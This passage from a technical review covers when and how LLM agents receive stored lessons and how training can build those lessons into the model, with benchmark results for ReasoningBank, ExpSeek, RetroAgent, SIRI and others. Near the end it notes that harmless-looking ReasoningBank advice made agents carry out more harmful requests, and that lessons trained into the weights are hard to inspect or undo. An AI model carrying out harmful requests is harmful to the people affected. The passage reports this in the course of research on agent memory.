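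Entropy was a weak guide to errors. When a correct search step was compared with an incorrect one, the incorrect step had the higher entropy about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For final answers, the figure was 72%. Agents often explore several options for good reasons, so high entropy does not always mean an error.

Despite this, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 32.2% to 41.5% with Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 45.3% with Qwen3-32B. An improved version of ReasoningBank, which supplies its lessons at the start, reached 34.8% and 39.3%. Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent deep into a long search has trouble finding the one useful sentence among its initial lessons, and may not understand an abstract lesson even after finding it.

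A further experiment tests the timing of the help separately from its form, using Qwen3-8B on two of the benchmarks, GAIA and xbench. The table gives accuracy in per cent and average time per question in seconds.

| When the agent got help | Form of the help | GAIA | Time | xbench | Time |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Never | – | 29.1 | 67 | 25.6 | 51 |
| At uncertain steps | Written for the situation | 36.9 | 128 | 37.2 | 144 |
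| At every second step | Written for the situation | 38.8 | 330 | 36.4 | 300 |
| When Claude Sonnet 4 judged it necessary | Written for the situation | 39.5 | 371 | 36.6 | 315 |
| At uncertain steps | Most similar stored record | 30.9 | 111 | 27.8 | 88 |

Showing help only when the agent was uncertain cut the time taken by more than half but hardly changed accuracy. The form of the help affected accuracy far more. With the same trigger, an unedited record from memory added about 2 points, while guidance written for the situation added 8 to 12.

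In one case, the agent had to count the films distributed by Universal that had earned more than a billion dollars. It had relied on search snippets and wrongly included a Spider-Man film, which Sony distributed. The guidance was to use box-office sites that list each film's distributor, and to check both the distributor and the earnings.

Much of this benefit may come from having a second model look at the problem. When Zhang and colleagues removed the stored records and kept only the model that writes the guidance, much of the improvement remained, so that part didn't come from past experience. The guidance came from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, far larger than either agent. Size isn't the whole explanation, though, because a writer with only 4 billion parameters still raised the 32B agent's accuracy by 5.2 points on GAIA and 9.7 on xbench.

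### Learning when to ask

An agent's sense of when it needs help can itself be trained. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Only When Needed*, treat a request for past experience as one of the actions available to the agent. Whenever the agent makes a request during training, the system returns to the same point and lets it continue without one. It compares the two continuations by

Δ = (R₁ − R₀) + λ(T₀ − T₁)/T₀

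Here R₁ and T₁ are the reward and the number of steps with the request, R₀ and T₀ are the same quantities without it, and λ sets how much a shorter attempt counts. The agent gets a bonus if Δ is positive and a penalty if it is negative, so it learns both when to ask and what to ask for.

This is close to the direct test of step-level guidance described at the start, because the history is identical up to the request. However, each comparison can use just one pair of attempts, so some results will be due to luck, as some were in the replays by Canale and Soulis.

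With Qwen2.5-7B, the trained agent completed 73.5% of ScienceWorld tasks, while an agent that combined ordinary reinforcement learning with Reflexion completed 55.5%. On ALFWorld the lead was much smaller, 71.3% to 67.2%. These gaps reflect the whole system, including its richer memory. To measure the effect of the paired comparison alone, Cai and colleagues removed it from a version of the agent that didn't continue training during the test. Success on ScienceWorld fell from 70.5% to 65.0%, and the average attempt grew from 17 steps to 27. Learning when to ask seems to have reduced the number of steps more than it raised the success rate.

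The method needs an environment that can return exactly to an earlier state. Text games allow this, but an agent that has sent an email or placed an order can't go back and try the other branch.

### Why can AutoGuide check at every step?

AutoGuide checks its memory at every step but shows a guideline only when one matches the situation, so it doesn't contradict the evidence against showing lessons at every step. Without that condition, an every-step policy always adds text, even when the memory holds nothing useful.

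The form of a lesson matters as well as its timing. AutoGuide's guidelines are specific to a situation, whereas a general insight is no more precise when shown later in the task. This fits the ExpSeek result, in which text written for the current step did much better than the most similar stored record.

Matching works well only if situations recur in a recognisable form, as on a forum site where many tasks pass through the same main page. When Edy and colleagues compared the two methods on AppWorld, the agent completed 44.3% of tasks without memory, 44.0% with AutoGuide and 59.0% with ExpeL. ExpeL also beat AutoGuide on two other benchmarks, one of customer service and one of office work. Fu and colleagues had found the opposite ranking on ALFWorld, WebShop and WebArena. One possible reason for the difference is that an agent writing code needs to know an app's conventions before it plans,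 and it may see a guideline tied to a particular situation only after the plan has gone wrong.

Zhao and colleagues, who developed ExpeL, ran into a similar problem with stored trajectories in 2023. ExpeL normally chooses its examples by task and keeps them until the task ends. When the researchers instead kept replacing them with examples whose reasoning best matched the agent's latest thought, the success rate on ALFWorld fell from 59.0% to 48.5%. They suggest that changing the examples mid-task made the agent unstable.

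This isn't a pure test of timing either, because the way of choosing examples changed too. A thought such as "the mug isn't in this drawer" could come from almost any household task, so searching with it might retrieve an attempt at heating an egg when the agent needs to clean a mug, whereas searching with the original request would not.

### Holding back the details

A system can also show general lessons at the start and save the details for when something goes wrong. The agent in *Agent Memory Distillation* (2026) receives lessons about the overall workflow and its subtasks before it begins. It receives examples of how to use a function only after a call to that function fails.

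Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *REM*, tested a policy of this kind on 99 software bugs, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. At the start, the agent reads a short document that explains where the fault was in a related bug, what caused it, and how an earlier agent fixed and checked it. The system also holds a longer record of the earlier agent's edits, which it shows only after one of the new agent's tests fails and removes after a single step.

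| When the agent saw the detailed record | Bugs fixed |
|---|---:|
| Never | 26.9% |
| From its first edit | 25.3% |
| After a failed test, then kept in view | 24.9% |
| After a failed test, then removed | 27.6% |

Without any memory, the agent fixed 24.9% of the bugs. The full policy did best, but none of its leads was statistically significant, and it beat the short document alone by less than one bug per run. If the pattern is real, the main benefit of showing the record only briefly is avoiding the harm of keeping it in view. Chen and colleagues reason that leaving another agent's solution in the prompt can bias every later step.

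### Do stronger models need lessons less?

In the ExpWeaver experiments, stronger models generally asked for help less often. On ALFWorld with ReasoningBank, Qwen3-32B made 2.17 requests per task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made 0.82 and Qwen3.5-397B made 0.43. GPT-5.2 made almost none there or in the other settings, except on HotpotQA with workflows, where it averaged 1.14 requests per question.

Under the on-request policy, a model that never requests lessons works without them. If GPT-5.2 does better under ExpWeaver than with lessons at the start, the improvement must come from leaving the lessons out, from the change in the instructions, or from chance, rather than from well-timed lessons.

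A model that doesn't ask for a lesson may still benefit from one. In the faithfulness study, GPT-5.2 with G-Memory still failed about a quarter of ALFWorld tasks. A model can also be confidently wrong, and then neither its own judgement nor its entropy will trigger a request.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of memory more directly by running five models with and without it. The three weakest, which fixed at most 31.3% of the bugs unaided, gained one to four percentage points from the short document. The two strongest lost two to nine points with every form of memory, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. The losses persisted when they supplied the document from the correct related bug, so poor retrieval wasn't the cause. They suspect the document displaces reasoning that a strong model would have done well by itself. Each model ran only once per condition, so the direction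 of the effect is better supported than its size.

Some lessons still help strong models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 80.6% of AppWorld tasks without memory, and the lessons that Edy and colleagues built with GPT-5.4 models added 8.3 points. Hints about WorkArena's office software also helped GPT-5. In both environments, the agent has to know how particular software behaves. Even a strong model can't always work this out in advance, so it has more use for these lessons than for common-sense advice, such as where people keep their pans.

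## Can training turn written lessons into better single actions?

If a model can't work out the right action from a written lesson, a researcher with access to the weights can train the model instead. Ideally, training produces a new policy π′ that no longer needs the lesson ℓ:

π′(a⁺ | hₜ) ≥ π(a⁺ | hₜ, ℓ)

The new agent would then take the better action a⁺ at least as often without the lesson as the old agent did with it. This would go further than ExpWeaver, whose advantage grew with reinforcement learning but whose agent still read its lessons.

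### Training on corrected attempts

In self-training, an agent attempts many tasks and the system trains it on the attempts that succeeded. On hard tasks there are few successes to learn from. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Re-ReST*, added a second model, the reflector, to repair some of the failures:

1. The agent attempts each training task three times, and the environment checks the results.
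2. The reflector reads each failed attempt with the environment's feedback and writes a corrected version.
3. The environment checks the corrections too.
4. The system trains the agent on everything that succeeded, including the successful corrections.

The agent therefore learns from corrected actions, not from advice about them. After training it works alone, with no reflector and no success signal.

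On ALFWorld, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters completed 8.9% of the test tasks before training, 37.3% after ordinary self-training and 51.4% after self-training that included the corrected attempts. The corrected attempts added 19 completed tasks out of 134, probably too many to be noise. The reflector had raised the share of training tasks with a successful attempt from 11.2% to 48.0%. On 500 HotpotQA questions, the 13-billion-parameter version scored 20.0%, 27.6% and 29.6% in the same three conditions, so the corrections added only ten right answers. Sampling up to six attempts per question did not match the reflector's results.

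### Rewarding partial progress

Re-ReST learns nothing from a failure that the reflector can't repair. *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives such failures their own reward. It builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent attempts the same task several times and training makes the actions from above-average attempts more likely.

After each attempt, the agent writes a lesson and estimates what share of the task it completed, φ. It then earns an extra reward of

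max(0, φ − Φ)

where Φ is the highest average success rate it has reached on that task in earlier rounds. A WebShop agent that finds the right product but fails to buy it can earn this reward early in training. Once it usually succeeds, the same partial progress earns nothing.

The system shows stored lessons to the agent in half of its attempts. It picks the lessons with the highest score

S = αs + (1 − α)(u + κ√(ln N / n))

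Here s is the similarity between the current task and the one behind the lesson, and u is a running average of how well the agent did after reading the lesson. The system has retrieved this lesson n times and made N retrievals in total. The square root is a bonus for lessons the system has rarely retrieved. α sets the weight of similarity, and κ, which Zhang and colleagues set to 1, scales the bonus.

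Suppose α is 0.3, N is 100, and two lessons both have a similarity of 0.8. One has a usefulness of 0.7 after 25 retrievals and scores 1.03. The other has a usefulness of 0.5 but only four retrievals, and it scores 1.34, so the system tries it first.

The table gives success rates in per cent for Qwen-2.5-7B, averaged over three runs. GiGPO is a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle. In the last row, training also rewards the agent for judging correctly whether its attempt succeeded.

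| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | MineSweeper |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GRPO | 77.3 | 66.9 | 11.2 | 39.3 |
| GiGPO | 90.8 | 72.8 | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| RetroAgent | 91.7 | 78.9 | 32.6 | 47.9 |
| RetroAgent, trained reflection | 95.6 | 82.3 | 38.3 | 48.2 |

Much of RetroAgent's lead over GRPO on WebShop does not come from lessons. RetroAgent also discounts rewards from later steps, which alone raised GRPO from 66.9% to 74.7%. Adding the progress reward to discounted GRPO brought the rate to 79.7%, and adding lessons instead brought it to 78.6%. With both, the rate was 78.9%, so lessons added nothing to the progress reward until the agent was also learning to reflect.

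The choice of lessons mattered too. When the system chose lessons without the bonus for rarely used ones, the success rate fell to about 70%, below the rate with no lessons, although these results varied widely between runs. Like ReMe's success ratio, the usefulness score credits a lesson with successes the agent would have had anyway. RetroAgent could correct for this, since half of its attempts use no lessons.

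### Asking what each action contributed

RetroAgent gives every action in an attempt the same credit, so training also reinforces the useless actions in a good attempt. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu and colleagues looked for an efficient way to score actions separately. They used JEV, the decision model that often put an object down before heating it, this time to judge actions that other agents had already taken.

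JEV read 462 complete ALFWorld trajectories, with the outcome labels hidden, and answered one of two questions about each action. Its average scores, from 0 to 1, were:

| Type of action | Will the task succeed? | Did this action help? |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completed a subgoal | 0.632 | 0.659 |
| Other | 0.604 | 0.440 |
| Changed nothing | 0.577 | 0.298 |

Within a single trajectory, the judge scored actions that completed a subgoal only 0.05 higher than actions that changed nothing when it was asked about success. When it was asked about the action's contribution, the gap was 0.36. A judge that can see how the attempt ended gives the same answer about success at every step. In the earlier notation, its estimate of V is always close to R, so the credit cₜ is close to zero.

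Including the later steps helps with the second question. In one trajectory, an agent put an unheated mug in a cabinet, took it out again, heated it and put it back. Using only the steps up to each action, JEV scored the premature placement 0.79 and opening the microwave 0.20. Using the whole trajectory, it scored them 0.60 and 0.76.

Liu and colleagues then used these scores to train other models. They added each action's score s, relative to the group average s̄, to the usual GRPO credit:

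credit = outcome credit + 0.5(s − s̄)

The next table shows success rates in per cent for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Question to JEV | What JEV saw | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None (GRPO) | – | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| Will the task succeed? | Steps up to the action | 79.0 | 67.7 |
| Did this action help? | Steps up to the action | 78.3 | 66.6 |
| Will the task succeed? | Whole trajectory | 69.3 | 68.3 |
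| Did this action help? | Whole trajectory | 82.9 | 71.4 |

The last two rows differ only in the question, so the question accounts for almost 14 points on ALFWorld. The GRPO figures come from an earlier paper, so that comparison is less exact. The averages cover three test runs of each trained agent, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs.

JEV completed only 42.9% of the same ALFWorld tasks when it chose the actions itself. The small model trained with its scores did better because recognising a useful step afterwards is easier than choosing it in advance. JEV's scores also helped the larger Qwen2.5-7B, which completed 83.8% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 77.6% with GRPO alone, and 73.6% of WebShop requests, compared with 66.1%. The scores cost $22 to $30 per training run.

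This method involves no written lessons at all, so the agent never has to turn a diagnosis in words into an action.

### Practising recovery from mistakes

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, do use written lessons, but only during training. Their goal is an agent that notices and repairs mistakes while it acts. They built 557 simulated tool environments, made some tool calls fail, and ran nine models on the same tasks. From pairs of successful and failed attempts, a model wrote 1,170 lessons about recovering from errors. The lessons helped to produce three kinds of training example:

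- **Local repair:** the system returns to the agent's first mistake, shows it the matching lesson, and lets it continue.
- **Fresh start:** the agent begins the task again with the lesson in its prompt.
- **User correction:** a simulated user rewrites the lesson as a message to the agent after its mistake.

The system keeps only attempts that pass an automatic check, then deletes the lesson from the stored prompt. It keeps the user's message, since real users send corrections. In the first two kinds of example, the agent therefore learns to make the same recovery without the advice that prompted it.

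A second stage uses reinforcement learning. The agent acts without lessons, and the system calculates how much more likely each action would have been with one:

Δ = log π(aₜ | hₜ, ℓ) − log π(aₜ | hₜ)

In practice the system does this for every token, and training gives the most weight to tokens with a large positive Δ. The training signal is therefore nearly the same as the first section's test for step-level guidance. However, Δ measures only whether the lesson favours an action, so training can reinforce a bad action if the lesson is wrong.

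Qwen3-8B averaged 40.2 across five tool-use benchmarks without training and 58.6 with Agent-Reflex. It averaged 44.7 with Reflexion and 37.9 with ExpeL. Reflexion and ExpeL leave the model's weights unchanged, so Agent-Reflex's lead over them also reflects the benefit of training on many environments. EnvScaler, which trains on simulated environments without written lessons, reached 50.9, and the best method of that kind reached 53.6.

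Removing one part of the system at a time gives a better idea of what the lessons contributed. On customer-service tasks with deliberate tool errors and confusing users, the full system scored 45.9. The score fell to 41.3 without the local-repair examples and to 43.7 without the signal based on Δ. The local-repair examples, which give practice at the point of the mistake, seem to have helped most, though Dong and colleagues report no error margins for these differences.

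### Does the gain remain without the lesson?

The best test is to train an agent with lessons and then take them away. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SIRI*, did this on WebShop with Qwen2.5-7B. Their method has three phases:

1. The agent trains with GiGPO until it has enough successful attempts.
2. It writes lessons from its own successes and attempts each task both with and without them. The system keeps lessons that raise the average reward.
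3. The system takes attempts in which lessons helped, removes the lessons from the prompt, and trains the agent to produce the same actions. Actions with more credit count for more.

| Agent | Lessons in the prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| GiGPO only | No | 72.8% |
| After phase 2 | Yes | 80.5% |
| After phase 2 | No | 71.9% |
| After phase 3 | No | 81.3% |

After the second phase, the agent lost its whole gain when it had no lessons to use. After the third, it did as well without lessons as it had with them. Ordinary reinforcement learning continued during the third phase, so some of the recovery may come from extra training. On ALFWorld, the final agent reached 93.0%, only about two points above GiGPO.

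RetroAgent has no phase that removes the lessons, but half of its training attempts don't use them. When Zhang and colleagues withheld lessons during the WebShop test, the success rate fell from 78.9% to 76.8%, and from 82.3% to 77.1% for the version with trained reflection. They conclude that the agent had largely absorbed the feedback. Most of the gain over plain GRPO remained, but the lead over GRPO with discounting, which scored 74.7%, shrank to about two points, within the variation between runs.

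An agent trained to copy one that reads lessons can also copy its mistakes. *MDSKILL* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two directions of training on WebShop. In the forward direction, the agent without lessons learned to act like the agent with them. In the reverse direction, the agent with lessons learned from successful attempts made without them. Both helped, but the reverse direction worked better, even in tests without lessons. The two agents share weights, so training one also changes the other.

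Jin and colleagues blame unreliable lessons that the agent wrote itself. Their full method copies lesson-guided behaviour only where it succeeded more often than acting without lessons. It also keeps lessons about understanding the situation, choosing actions and monitoring progress separate. With Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters, the method improved on the best earlier methods by up to 7.1% on ALFWorld and 8.1% on WebShop.

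All these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they don't show whether much stronger models, which already need fewer lessons, would gain as much from this kind of training.

### Lessons matched to steps, over several rounds

How a system presents lessons during training matters even when the final agent reads none. In *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions by searching the web. The teacher was a copy of the model that received either the same lessons throughout the task or a selection for each step. After one round of training with lessons that Qwen had written itself, the student scored 31.2% on the WebWalkerQA benchmark when its teacher received a selection for each step, compared with 23.2% when the teacher received the same lessons throughout.

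By the third round, the student whose teacher always saw the same lessons answered without using any tool in 63.8% of cases, while the other student never did. Chen and colleagues suggest that the teacher had received advice about finishing a task when it should still have been searching. Training can thus teach a student to repeat the mistakes that a badly timed lesson causes in its teacher.

The benefits of general lessons lasted longer than those of specific ones. Specific lessons, 74.4% of which named a website or address, helped in the first round, but later the agent did worse than before any training. General lessons matched to each step avoided some of this decline. Results were most stable when the model that read the lessons carried out the whole attempt and the student trained only on successful attempts, much as in Re-ReST. The general wording that makes an insight hard to apply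 in a prompt may therefore help in training, if a model selects the right insight for each step.

Showing an agent a lesson it has already absorbed through training can make it less accurate. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to work without helpful text such as system prompts, game advice and guidance for mathematics problems. Restoring the original text lowered accuracy in 8 of 14 combinations of model and task. When training also penalized the models for answering differently with and without the text, the share of correct answers that became wrong after the text was restored fell by an average of 7.2 percentage points.

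### What happens to a lesson in the weights?

A person can read, correct or delete a lesson in a prompt, but once a model has been trained on that lesson, deleting the text doesn't undo its effect on the weights. Zhang and colleagues argue in *RetroAgent* that experience held only in weights is hard to retrieve and inspect, which is one reason their system also keeps written lessons.

Developers can save the lessons they used for training, but that list won't show which ones changed the agent or how. To undo a bad lesson, they may have to retrain from an earlier version of the model. As the faithfulness experiments showed, lessons kept in the prompt may not explain an agent's behaviour either, but deleting one at least ends its direct influence.

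This matters most for lessons that look harmless, such as the ordinary advice from ReasoningBank that made agents carry out more harmful requests. If an agent had learned that advice through training, removing the memory would not undo the change. Chen and colleagues warn that more stable training can also reinforce incorrect, biased or unsafe behaviour, and they recommend filtering the attempts and auditing the lessons.
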